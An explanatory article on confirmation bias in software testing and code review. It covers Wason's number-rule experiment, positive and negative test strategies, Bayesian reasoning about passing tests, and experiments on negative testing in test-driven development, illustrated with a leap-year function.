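# Confirmation bias in testing and reviewing code believed to be correct

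## How people test a belief, and what that means for code

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since about 1960. Software researchers took it up around 1990, because a programmer who checks a program usually starts out believing that it works. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles from 1990 to 2016. Of these, 23 covered confirmation bias, more than any other bias except anchoring (the pull of a first number or idea on later judgments). The paper links confirmation bias to programmers' common habit of writing tests to confirm that code works instead of trying to make it fail. The same worry now applies to code written by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run tools and can submit changes with limited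 human direction. Their code is plausible, but somebody still has to check it.

A specification is a statement of what a program is supposed to do. A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The test oracle is the source of that answer, usually an expected value that someone has written into the test. Code review means reading a proposed change to a program before anyone accepts it. On many projects, the change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code base.

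SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to the field, defines testing as checking behaviour on a finite set of cases drawn from a usually infinite set of possible ones. Someone therefore has to choose the cases, and a person who already believes the code is right may choose them badly.

### Wason's number rule

In the classic demonstration, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to find the rule. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each set, and after every set Wason said whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident of it. If a student announced a wrong rule, Wason said so and the student carried on, for up to 45 minutes in all.

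The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right with their first announcement, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. One nineteen-year-old's record sheet shows that she tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, got a yes each time, and announced that each number is two more than the last. She could not have learned from any of these sets that she was wrong, because any set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order.

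Students whose first announced rule was correct tried eight sets of numbers on average before announcing it, compared with 3.68 for those whose first rule was wrong. A larger share of their sets also conflicted with an idea they had already written down. Their ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set a student tried still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

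Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task doesn't look scientific. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 29 students and one puzzle, and he saw some of the difficulty himself. People who know number-series puzzles may assume that only one rule could fit. And of the thirteen students who announced a single wrong rule, ten got it right on their next announcement, so being told once that they were wrong was enough to correct them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) describes later experiments in which undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming cases when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. Some of what looks like reluctance to test a belief may come from the difficulty of inventing and testing a hypothesis at the same time.

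### When a positive test can prove a belief wrong

Researchers have since given puzzles of this type to software developers. But Wason designed the 2-4-6 task so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead, which matters for anyone applying its lesson to code. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, asked what happens when the task is structured differently.

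Klayman and Ha describe what the students did in neutral terms, as a positive test strategy. A positive test tries a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property of interest, while a negative test tries a case that it predicts will lack the property. People mostly run positive tests, and whether that works depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. Only positive tests can find false positives, which are cases the hypothesis wrongly includes, and only negative tests can find false negatives, which are cases it wrongly leaves out. The hypothesis "goes up in twos" has no false positives, since every set that goes up in twos fits the true rule, so positive tests could never show that it was wrong.

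Suppose, for example, that a programmer writes a function that is meant to return yes if a year is a leap year and no otherwise, but gets the rule wrong. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years, and 1900 and 2023 are not. The rule in the code corresponds to the hypothesis, so a positive test is a year for which the code returns yes.

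| The code returns yes if the year divides by… | How the rule is wrong | Positive test that exposes it | Negative test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | too broad | 1900 | none exists |
| 400 | too narrow | none exists | 2024 |
| 4 but not 400 | both at once | 1900 | 2000 |

Code that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year reverses Wason's situation. A year that isn't divisible by 4 is never a leap year, so the code is right about every year outside its rule. A tester who has learned to look for disconfirmation, and therefore tries 2021, 2022 and 2023, will see only correct answers. The fault shows only at a year such as 1900, for which the code wrongly returns yes. If the code checks for divisibility by 400 instead, the situation is the same as Wason's. The code is right about 1600, 2000 and 2400, and only a year outside its rule, such as 2024, exposes the fault.

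Klayman and Ha separate two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is trying cases that you predict will lack the property, and the other is trying the cases most likely to prove you wrong. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second, while the experiments had mostly measured the first. The two coincide in Wason's task but not in general.

A tester usually can't know in advance which way the rule is wrong. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are nonetheless the better bet under two conditions: the property is rare (fewer than half of all cases have it), and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. The reasoning is short. If the hypothesis covers exactly as many cases as the true rule, then for every case it wrongly includes there must be one that it wrongly leaves out. The two kinds of error are equal in number, but the false positives sit in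 the smaller pool, where a random draw is more likely to hit one. If p is the share of cases with the property,

chance that a positive test exposes an error ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p.

Leap years make up 97 of every 400, so p is 0.2425 and the ratio is about 3.1. If a leap-year rule marks the correct number of years as leap years, a randomly chosen positive test is about three times as likely to expose a fault as a randomly chosen negative one.

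Even the right kind of test can miss the fault if the tester doesn't think about where the exceptions are. In every 400 years, 100 are divisible by 4, and only three of those are not leap years. A random positive test of code that uses the divisible-by-4 rule therefore has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and twenty such tests would miss it more than half the time. Nobody picks years at random, though, and the divisible-by-4 rule is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester who sticks to years within living memory will never see it fail.

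Which cases to check also depends on which error is worse. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who would rather pass over a good candidate than hire an incompetent one, and so does well to check the people judged competent. Similarly, if it is worse for a login check to let a stranger in than to lock a customer out, the accounts it admits deserve most of the attention.

They also report an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that changed only the labels in Wason's task. The experimenter called each set of numbers "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (everything else) instead of saying yes or no. People succeeded far more often, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both. A programmer could do the same by asking what makes a year an ordinary one rather than a leap year. The divisible-by-400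 code treats any year that doesn't divide by 400 as ordinary, and trying a few of those soon leads to 2024, which is a leap year.

### What software researchers call a positive test

Software researchers borrowed these terms and changed their meaning. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, describe positive test strategy as the tendency to test a hypothesis with cases that aim to support it. That definition depends on the tester's aim, whereas Klayman and Ha's depends on what the hypothesis predicts. Experimenters can't tell the aim from a test case, so they classify cases by their inputs. Broadly, a positive test case covers specified or valid behaviour and a negative one covers unspecified or invalid behaviour, though the exact division varies between studies.

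For the leap-year function, the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 are all valid inputs with answers that follow from the specification, so all four are positive tests in the software sense. The word "banana" or an empty field would be a negative test. If the code checks only divisibility by 400, the year 2024 exposes the fault, and it is a negative test for Klayman and Ha but a positive test for a software researcher. A tester who entered only invalid inputs like "banana" would score very well on the software measure and find none of the faults in the table.

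The two usages are closest if we take the tester's hypothesis to be "this program does what the specification says". Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, had people talk aloud while they tested, and their results support the idea that the specification drives testers' hypotheses. Under that hypothesis, every case in the specification is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense as well, but any fault in the specified behaviour is a false positive, which only a positive test can find.

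In the experiments of the 1990s, people used roughly four positive tests for every negative one. They neglected invalid and unspecified input, and programs fail on such input often enough for that to matter, though these results alone don't show that people were avoiding evidence against their beliefs.

### Choosing checks, reading results, stopping

A preference for positive tests isn't a bias in itself. In the review chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie reserves the term confirmation bias for testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically produces too much confidence in it. By that standard, choosing easy tests wastes effort but doesn't distort belief, provided that the tester takes into account how easy they were when the code passes. McKenzie concludes from the psychological literature that neither the way people choose tests nor the way they evaluate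 results seems to produce confirmation bias alone, but that some combinations do. It helps to look at these two stages separately, and to add a third, the decision to stop testing.

People tend to choose evidence that supports what they already think. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders and colleagues (2022) showed participants two patches of dots and asked which held more. Participants then had four seconds to look again at either patch before choosing a second time. The task required comparing the patches, so favouring one had no obvious benefit, yet participants spent longer on the one they had already chosen. This bias was stronger when they had been more confident, and the stronger it was, the less often they changed their minds. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the viewing times in some sessions, and in those sessions unequal viewing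 no longer made people stick to their first choice. The chosen patch stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn participants' attention. Comparing dots is also very different from checking code, but the result suggests that it matters whether the person who holds the belief also picks the checks.

Misreading results is a separate failing. McKenzie describes an imaginary planet with equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. One in ten Gloms wears a hula hoop, and half of the Fizos do. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom should move from 50 per cent confidence to 64 on learning that it wears no hoop, or to 17 on learning that it wears one. When researchers put equivalent questions to participants, the average answers were 62 and 27. People judged the weak supporting evidence about right but gave too little weight to the evidence against their belief. They had no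 stake in the answer, so this error can happen without any wish to be right.

The best evidence on when people stop gathering information concerns what they want to be true. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory sometimes made the other product. Each participant had "invested" in one type of factory and earned a bonus for being in it, whatever they answered, so their answers affected their pay only through accuracy. They still stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they concluded that they were in the factory they wanted. They misjudged 31 per cent of the unwanted factories and 25 per cent of the wanted ones. The pattern held in a second study with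 92 people.

An essay on the website Read the Sequences calls it motivated stopping when a person ends a search because the best answer so far is welcome, and motivated continuation when they keep searching because it is unwelcome. A programmer who accepts the first pass and reruns every failure does both. In the data, though, stopping early can't be fully separated from interpreting evidence favorably. Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model of how evidence builds up to a decision, and in the version that fit best, participants started slightly closer to the welcome answer and also gave welcome evidence more weight. Part of the early stopping therefore came from how they interpreted the evidence.

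### What a passing test is worth

Some arithmetic makes the difference between these failings easier to see. Take a programmer who is 90 per cent sure that a piece of code is right, and assume for now that right code always passes its tests. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

P(right | pass) = P(right) / [P(right) + P(faulty) × P(pass | faulty)].

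How much a pass raises a given starting belief depends on the last term, the probability that faulty code would pass the test. If faulty code would pass a routine test 95 per cent of the time, one pass raises the belief from 0.90 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95), or about 0.905. Five independent routine passes raise it to about 0.921. If faulty code would pass a more probing test only 40 per cent of the time, a single pass on that test raises the belief from 0.90 to about 0.957. Reaching that level with routine tests would take eighteen independent passes.

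Assuming that the tests are independent also overstates the evidence from repeated passes. If the divisible-by-4 code gets 2016 right, it will also get 2020, 2024 and 2028 right, so those three passes add no evidence against that fault. On these figures, code is also much more likely to fail the probing test, which it does 6 times in 100, than the routine test, which it fails once in 200.

A programmer who runs five routine tests and ends up with a belief of 0.921 that the code is correct has tested lazily, but her belief matches the evidence. She shows confirmation bias if she treats those five passes as if they came from probing tests and ends up at 0.999. Similarly, stopping after one routine pass with a belief of 0.905 is honest, even though it is very little testing. But if she stops there when she likes the result and demands ten more runs when she doesn't, she is applying two standards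 of proof to the same claim.

The starting figure of 0.90 is not a bias if nine in ten comparable changes from the same source have turned out to be right. A programmer who started at 0.50 to seem impartial would be ignoring that record. In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) point out that research on beliefs usually uses "bias" to mean a departure from some model of correct reasoning, and that under a model that allows for unreliable sources, it is reasonable to examine unlikely evidence more critically. McKenzie gives the example of a person who hears that the Earth is shaped like a cone and dismisses the report.

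Failing tests can also be unreliable. Suppose that correct code fails a certain test 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the test data are sometimes wrong, while faulty code fails it 60 per cent of the time. After one failure, someone who was 90 per cent sure the code was correct should be about 43 per cent sure, and someone who was 50 per cent sure should be about 8 per cent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result. The first person has good reason to check the test before changing the code, though this may look to others like making excuses.

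Reviewers make a mistake when they count the same belief twice. Pilgrim and colleagues quote an older diagnosis by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, who said that people can reasonably interpret new evidence in light of what they know, but are wrong to discount evidence because of a belief and then use it to strengthen that belief. In the model by Pilgrim and colleagues, people can make this mistake without any motive. They update their beliefs about a claim and its source together, then forget that the two are connected. A reviewer could likewise approve a pull request because its author is reliable, think better of the author because the pull request looked fine, and bring that higher opinion to the next one, although nobody has run a test in between. The model is a theory of how such biases could arise, not a measurement of reviewers. But it suggests that a reviewer's initial confidence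 in a change, such as 0.90, should be based on how many of the author's earlier changes later proved faulty.

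## The 1990s experiments on positive and negative software tests

Most early demonstrations of positive test strategy used abstract puzzles like Wason's. In the early 1990s, Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley, Clifford Mynatt, Diane Rohlman and Keith Instone looked for it in people testing software. Later researchers have usually cited the group's main result, a large surplus of positive tests, as evidence of confirmation bias. That interpretation needs further argument, because testers who follow the specification may just be doing what they were asked to do.

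### Sorting tests by equivalence class

The participants did functional testing, which means checking a program's behaviour against what it is supposed to do, without regard to how the code works. Testers often choose inputs by dividing the possible ones into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that the program should treat the same way, so that one member can stand in for the rest. A class is valid if the program should accept its inputs and invalid if it should refuse them.

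Suppose the leap-year function should accept any whole year from 1583, the first full year of the Gregorian calendar, to 9999.

| Equivalence class | Example | Valid or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Years that don't divide by 4 | 2023 | valid |
| Years that divide by 4 but not by 100 | 2024 | valid |
| Years that divide by 100 but not by 400 | 1900 | valid |
| Years that divide by 400 | 2000 | valid |
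| Whole numbers below 1583 | 1200 | invalid |
| Whole numbers above 9999 | 12000 | invalid |
| Numbers with a fraction | 2024.5 | invalid |
| Text | banana | invalid |
| Nothing at all | an empty field | invalid |

In their 1994 study, Leventhal and colleagues counted a test as positive if its input came from a valid class and negative if the input came from an invalid one. They also used boundary conditions, the values at the edge of a class. Here 1583 and 9999 would be positive tests, and 1582 and 10000 would be negative ones.

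Teasley and colleagues instead classified tests by the specification. A test was positive if it used what the specification described and negative if it went outside it. This rule agrees with the equivalence-class rule as long as the specification covers only valid input. But if the specification also covers invalid input, such as "banana", a test of that input is negative under the equivalence-class rule and positive under Teasley's. Later researchers changed the definition again for this reason.

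Leventhal and colleagues wrote their specifications at three levels of completeness. A minimal specification only sketched the program's features. A positive-only specification described what the program does with valid input, and a positive/negative specification also described what it does with invalid input. For the leap-year function, the minimal version might be a single line, such as "The program tells the user whether a year is a leap year." The positive-only version would give a rule for each of the four valid classes in the table, and the positive/negative version would add that the program shows an error message for any input other than a whole number from 1583 to 9999.

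### Four positive tests for every negative one

The best-known figure from this research comes from a review by Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993) of their own work, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*. They reported that testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program works as tests that challenged it. The review covered naturalistic testing tasks as well as tasks modelled on the usual laboratory ones, so the figure is a rough summary across different settings. *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (Calikli and Bener, 2015) says that testers are four times more likely to choose a positive test than a negative one, which makes the ratio sound more like a fixed trait than it is. The ratio must also depend on the program and on what the tester knows about it.

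With four valid inputs for every invalid one, ten tests of the leap-year function include eight valid years and two invalid inputs. Eight well-chosen years can cover each valid class twice, but two invalid inputs leave at least three of the five invalid classes untested.

### Expertise, fuller specifications and errors

Teasley and colleagues ran two experiments with people of varying expertise. Participants tended to test only the intended functions described in the specification. Leventhal and colleagues published two studies later in 1994, the first of which varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. They found strong evidence of positive test bias in every condition, though its size varied.

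More expert testers showed less bias towards positive tests, but they still showed some. The advanced testers in these experiments were final-year undergraduates and graduate students in computer science, so the experiments mostly compared people at different stages of their studies. The results provide little evidence about professionals with decades of testing experience.

At least one later account also omits the partial effect of expertise. Calikli and Bener write that Teasley and colleagues observed experienced programmers and testers behaving in as confirmatory a way as novices, but Teasley and colleagues reported that expertise partly mitigated the bias. A team deciding whether to train its testers would draw different conclusions from the two versions.

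Fuller specifications helped too, again only partially, but the evidence is weaker. Only one of the two experiments by Teasley and colleagues showed the effect, although Leventhal and colleagues then found it in their own study. Klayman and Ha would have predicted an effect in this direction. In a passage quoted in Bolton's *I Wouldn't Have Seen It If I Hadn't Believed It* (2010), they say that people default to positive testing when they lack concrete information about the task or when the mental demands are high. A fuller specification supplies concrete information, and expertise presumably lowers the mental demands.

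The effect of specifications could, however, have a more mundane explanation. The positive/negative version gives testers ideas for negative tests. Someone who reads that the program shows an error message for text will probably type some text, which lowers her ratio of positive to negative tests even if she is no more willing to find the program wrong.

The findings conflict on whether errors in a program reduce positive test bias. The 1993 review listed the presence or absence of errors among the factors that may reduce it, but the 1994 study found that errors sometimes increased it. Leventhal and colleagues suspected that the types of software they had used were responsible, but did not resolve the question.

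Finding an error could either lower or raise a tester's measured positive test bias. Teasley and colleagues suggested that a tester who finds one error may start looking for others and become more adventurous. But suppose the leap-year function gets 1900 wrong. A sensible tester will next try 1800, 2100 and 2200, to see whether all such century years fail, and then 2000, to see whether the fault extends to years that divide by 400. These are all valid years and so count as positive tests, which raises her score for positive test bias even though she has stopped believing in the program and is trying to find out how it fails. We can only guess whether anything like this happened in 1994, but a measure based only on inputs can't rule it out.

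### Where testers get their hypotheses

A tester who enters 1900 may be checking a line of the specification or may suspect that the programmer forgot about century years. Leventhal and colleagues explored such hypotheses in their second study, which had participants talk aloud as they tested. The participants again tested in a biased way, and their hypotheses seemed to come from the specification.

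For the leap-year function, this would mean that a tester reads the rule about years divisible by 400, wonders whether the program follows it, and enters 2000. If the specification doesn't mention empty fields, she forms no hypothesis about them and doesn't try one. She then misses the negative test because she never thought of it, rather than because she didn't want to know whether the program would fail.

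According to the 1993 review, skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one to test and still showed positive test bias. So being given a specification can't be the whole cause of the bias. Testers may need some statement of what the program should do before they can test it, if only to know what output to expect.

If tests come from the specification, its mistakes should turn up in the tests as well. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017) describes an experiment in which test engineers derived test cases from specifications, some of which contained incorrect requirements. Correct specifications led to correct test cases in the control group, but the engineers' knowledge of the system did not make up for incorrect requirements. This is a more serious problem than a lopsided ratio of positive to negative tests. If the leap-year specification wrongly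 makes every year divisible by 4 a leap year, the tester will expect "yes" for 1900, and a program with the same fault will pass. Adding a test with invalid input, such as "banana", won't expose the fault.

Not everybody works from the specification this thoughtfully. *How do students test software units?* (2021) found that some students based their tests on inspecting code, even in an exercise that gave them only a specification. Others merely copied the examples from the exercise text. Copied examples would almost all count as positive tests, but the students who copied them had hardly formed a belief to protect. The study mentions that students lacked motivation and didn't take the time to think of other cases.

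### Is it a bias to follow the specification?

Mohanani and colleagues attribute the surplus of positive tests to confirmation bias. The experiments don't establish this, because other causes could also produce the surplus.

One alternative explanation is that the tester's job calls for mostly positive tests. Cem Kaner, a professor who has written widely on testing, lists many legitimate aims for it in *Software Testing as a Social Science* (2008), from finding important bugs to assessing whether a product conforms to its specification. If a customer has commissioned a program under a contract that contains a complete and correct specification, he says, a tester can answer the question "Do we have to pay for this software?" by testing against that specification. A tester with that assignment should spend most of her time on what the contract promises. Similarly, a participant in an experiment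 who receives a program and a description of it may reasonably assume that her task is to check one against the other.

Programmers can also write positive tests because their working method requires them. In test-driven development, they write each test before the code that has to pass it, so that the tests guide them towards the behaviour they want. In *TDDHQ*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark found a surprisingly high proportion of positive tests among people using this method, but concede that this "may not come as a surprise" given what the method involves.

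Kaner points out a limit to his own argument. Much software is written in-house to requirements that keep changing, so the specification is incomplete and is not the final authority. Checking the program against it is then only a first step in finding out whether the software will meet people's needs. A tester who stops at the specification in that situation has misjudged the job, whether or not confirmation bias plays a part.

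A different difficulty is that four to one has no obvious benchmark. It looks lopsided because one to one looks fair, but nothing makes one to one the right ratio. Suppose a program has v valid equivalence classes and w invalid ones, and a tester with no preference picks a class at random for each test. The expected ratio is then

positive tests ÷ negative tests = v / w.

For the leap-year function, v / w is 4/5, or 0.8, so a tester who runs four positive tests for each negative one favours valid input by a factor of five. For a payroll program with 40 valid classes, covering different tax bands and types of contract, and 10 invalid ones, v / w is 4, so a tester with the same four-to-one ratio shows no preference.

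The number of classes is partly subjective. Splitting "text" into letters, punctuation and emoji gives the leap-year function seven invalid classes instead of five. Counting individual inputs makes it even harder to set a ratio, since there are 8,417 valid years and no practical limit to the strings that aren't years. Testers could also match the way people will use the program. If 98 of every 100 entries are valid years, this would require 49 positive tests for each negative one. By that standard, a tester who runs only four positive tests for each negative one is giving invalid input unusually close attention.

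This problem affects the ratio more than the comparisons between groups. Novices and advanced students who test the same program from the same specification face the same classes, so the classes can't explain a difference between the groups. The partial effect of expertise is therefore better evidence than the ratio that some of the positive testing is avoidable. It doesn't show that novices were protecting a belief, since they may not have known which invalid inputs tend to cause trouble.

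The best evidence that testers do more than follow instructions is that Leventhal and colleagues found strong positive test bias regardless of condition, even with the positive/negative specifications. Those documents described what the program should do with invalid input, so a tester who simply worked through them would have run negative tests too. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of each document dealt with invalid input. The fullest specification imagined above for the leap-year function has four rules about valid years and one sentence about error messages, so a tester who ran one test for each would run four positive tests and one negative test.

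Confirmation bias in McKenzie's sense requires overconfidence, so to show it, researchers would also need to know how sure the testers were when they finished, which a count of tests doesn't record.

Another approach is to measure the bias separately from the testing, as *Cognitive Heuristics in Software Engineering* (Hegde, 2017) did. Testers with less confirmation bias got better results overall, which makes it more plausible that a habit of mind is involved. But people who reason carefully would probably do well on both measures, so the association doesn't show that reducing a tester's confirmation bias would improve her tests. Working conditions also matter outside the laboratory. *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports interviews with 12 practitioners, in which time pressure emerged as a major reason for confirmatory testing.

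The experiments provide good evidence of "positive test bias" if the term means only that testers tend to choose valid and specified input. They provide much weaker evidence that testers do this because they want or expect the program to be right.

### Why the researchers thought it harmful

Leventhal and colleagues argued that positive test bias may be counter-productive, because test data designed to show that the program doesn't work may expose more faults. They called the bias a critical concern that may seriously harm the quality of testing. If testers don't try invalid input, they will miss the faults it would expose, whether or not a cognitive bias is the reason.

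Whether neglecting negative tests does harm depends on where the faults are and how much damage they do. Suppose each positive test has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a new fault and each negative test a 20 per cent chance. Ten tests split eight to two will then expose 0.8 faults on average, while an even split will expose 1.25. But if a fault in ordinary use does ten times as much damage as one that only bad input can trigger, the eight-to-two split is better. Counting the less damaging kind of fault as 1 unit, it catches 4.4 units of damage and the even split catches 3.5. The ratio of positive to negative tests therefore can't show whether the neglect is harmful without separate evidence about defects. Čaušević and colleagues later collected some, and found that negative tests exposed more defects than positive ones.

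The talk-aloud result suggests a stronger reason for concern than the ratio does. Kaner observes that programmers find and fix most of their own bugs, so testers have to look for the ones programmers missed. If testers base their hypotheses on the specification, programmers probably do too. A programmer whose specification omits empty fields may write no code to handle them. A tester working from the same document will then write no test for them, so the problem will first appear when a user leaves a field empty.

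Based on their results, Leventhal and colleagues recommended writing complete and thorough specifications. This makes sense on either view of what testers are doing. If testers take their ideas from the specification, it should mention bad input, and this can work without first correcting a bias. The wording may matter a little. In the 2017 experiment on requirements, testers left out negatively worded requirements more often, although the difference was not statistically significant.

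No specification can list every way input can go wrong, and its author has blind spots as well. Bolton, who trains testers, suggests adding "unless" to a description of what a program does, then testing whatever comes next. For example, the leap-year function gives the right answer for any year the user enters, unless the user types a space after it.

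## Negative tests in test-driven development

In test-driven development, the programmer writes one test before writing the code, which reverses the usual order. She runs the test and watches it fail, because the feature doesn't exist yet. She then writes just enough code to make the test pass, tidies the code without changing what it does, and runs the test again. Programmers call this cycle red-green-refactor, after the colours in which testing tools usually show a failure and a pass.

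Writing the test before the code might be expected to reduce positive test bias, because the programmer has no code to believe in yet and must decide on the right answer before seeing what the program returns. The first failure also checks the test itself. Suppose an unfinished leap-year function always returns no. A test that 2023 is not a leap year passes immediately, so it doesn't distinguish a working function from an unfinished one. A test that 2024 is a leap year fails, as it should.

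But the initial failure shows only that a test can detect a missing feature. Code that checks for divisibility by 4 will pass the 2024 test, and the method doesn't then require the programmer to test 1900 or an empty field. In *Impact of Test Design Technique Knowledge on Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Sundmark and Punnekkat (2012) list the six steps they gave to students. The last step is to go back and write another test "if there are still requirements left in the specification". A student who follows these steps exactly stops when no requirements are left, and so never tests anything outside the specification.

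### The student experiments

The researchers gave those steps to 28 master's students at Mälardalen University in Sweden, who worked in teams before and after a ten-week course on testing. The course made no statistically significant difference to the teams' speed or the quality of their work. But their programs had about four bugs each, and negative tests could have found most of them.

A year later, the researchers measured how much negative tests find. In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark (2012) asked 14 master's students to write and test a program that calculates bowling scores. Seven, chosen at random, wrote their tests before the code, and the other seven wrote them after. All 14 worked without a time limit and stopped when they were satisfied.

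A test counted as negative if it used the program in a way that the requirements didn't specify. For example, if the requirements don't mention impossible throws, a game of twelve strikes is a positive test and a ball that knocks down eleven pins is a negative one. All the students used the same programming interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on everyone else's program. They counted one detected defect each time a test failed on a program.

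The researchers discarded seven tests that expected a wrong answer, which left 146 positive and 71 negative tests. The positive tests failed 226 times (1.5 failures per test) and the negative tests 348 times (4.9 per test). Negative tests made up 29 per cent of the tests in the group that wrote tests first and 36 per cent in the other group, so writing tests first did not produce more negative tests.

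The experiment had only 14 students, so none of these results is statistically reliable. *Test Case Quality in Test Driven Development*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Čaušević, Sundmark and Punnekkat, gives the figures for each student. The share of negative tests ranged from 8 to 47 per cent, and one student's tests produced 144 of the test-first group's 284 failures.

Similar shares of the positive and negative tests failed on at least one program (127 of 146 and 58 of 71, respectively). But the positive tests that failed did so on an average of 1.8 programs, compared with 6 for the negative tests. This suggests that many students had left out the same checks, whereas mistakes in the specified scoring varied more from program to program. One very poor program failed 143 of the 217 tests. Since only 58 negative tests failed on any program, at least 85 of the 226 positive failures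 came from that one. Without it, negative tests would have found at least four times as many defects per test as positive ones, instead of three.

The researchers also calculated a score that gives less weight to failures on poor programs. Each program's quality was the share of all tests it passed, and each test scored the sum of the qualities of the programs it failed on. A test that failed on two programs with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 1.3. Negative tests accounted for 61 per cent of the failures but 69 per cent of this score.

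The test-first and test-last groups barely differed on two standard measures of test quality, and neither measure would have revealed the missing checks. In both groups, the students' tests ran 96 per cent of the statements in their own programs on average, but that figure doesn't account for checks that nobody wrote. The other measure, the mutation score, is the share of small artificial faults, introduced into the code by a tool, that a set of tests detects. Tosun, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Unit Tests in Test-driven Development*, found an advantage for test-driven development on this measure among 24 professionals. Test-driven development may well lead to better tests of the code that exists, but the mutation score can't show whether the tests would detect an omission, because the tool only alters existing code.

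### The experiment at Infosys

Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues then repeated the experiment with professionals at Infosys, an Indian software company. They randomly assigned volunteers to test-driven development, test-driven development with negative testing, or writing tests after the code (*Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, 2013). The employees worked at their own computers in ten cities during two weeks of September 2012, according to *Industrial Study on Test Driven Development Challenges and Experience*, slides by Čaušević, Shukla and Punnekkat. The slides also mention suspicion among employees about being evaluated, which could have made some of them test more carefully than usual.

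Negative tests made up 29 per cent of all tests and revealed 71 per cent of the defects found. Both the larger number of positive tests and the difference in detection were statistically significant. The 29 per cent may overstate how often professionals write negative tests unprompted, because one of the three groups had support for writing them.

For every 100 tests and 100 defects, 29 negative tests found 71 defects, or 2.45 each, while 71 positive tests found 29, or 0.41 each. The ratio is

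(71 / 29) ÷ (29 / 71) ≈ 6.

In the experiment, a negative test found about six times as many defects as a positive one. This is the strongest evidence so far that neglecting negative tests leaves defects undetected, but the figure depends heavily on the experiment's design.

The result covers only defects that were still in the code when the programmers handed it in. It leaves out the faults they had already found and fixed by running positive tests as they worked, which programmers usually do. In test-driven development, they can't move on until each of those tests passes. Positive tests may look unproductive at the end because writing or running them has already led programmers to fix most of the faults the tests could detect. If programmers stopped writing positive tests, many of those faults would presumably return. The result supports adding negative tests to the positive ones, but not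 replacing five positive tests with one negative test.

The count also includes repeats. If ten leap-year programs all fail on an empty field and two of them get 1900 wrong, a test with an empty field scores ten and a test of 1900 scores two. Those scores fairly reflect each test's chance of exposing a fault in a program picked at random from the ten. But if three people each write the empty-field test, their tests score thirty in total, although the second and third reveal nothing new. Positive tests can repeat each other too, but in a small program many of the negative tests probably expose the same few missing checks, so counting repeats would favour negative tests.

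A harder problem is deciding what counts as a defect when the requirements don't cover the case. After an eleven-pin throw, one programmer's code may report an error while another's ignores the throw. A test that requires an error will fail on the second program and add one to the defect count, though neither program violates a requirement. Unless the instructions or the common interface settled such cases, some of the "defects" were disagreements about an unwritten rule. A team would still want to know about those disagreements, but they are different from errors in calculating bowling scores.

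### Adding equivalence partitioning

After studying the Infosys solutions, the researchers concluded that programmers had trouble deciding when to write negative tests because test-driven development gives no guidance on designing tests. Their remedy, TDDHQ (for "higher quality"), extends the cycle by having the programmer first choose an aspect of quality, such as robustness, and then a suitable technique for designing tests. She goes through the red and green steps for each test the technique requires, and moves to the next feature only after covering every chosen aspect.

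In the version of test-driven development that Čaušević and colleagues tried, programmers first tested the required functions and then checked robustness by equivalence partitioning, which means testing a member of each equivalence class. For the leap-year function, the programmer would test all five invalid classes in the second round, including the empty field. She wouldn't need to doubt her code to think of them, because identifying invalid classes is a routine part of the technique.

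The first evaluation used the bowling task again. The researchers randomly assigned 22 master's students to ordinary test-driven development or to the extended method.

| | Ordinary method | With equivalence partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 124 | 116 |
| Negative tests | 108 | 103 |
| Defects detected by positive tests | 169 | 186 |
| Defects detected by negative tests | 576 | 692 |
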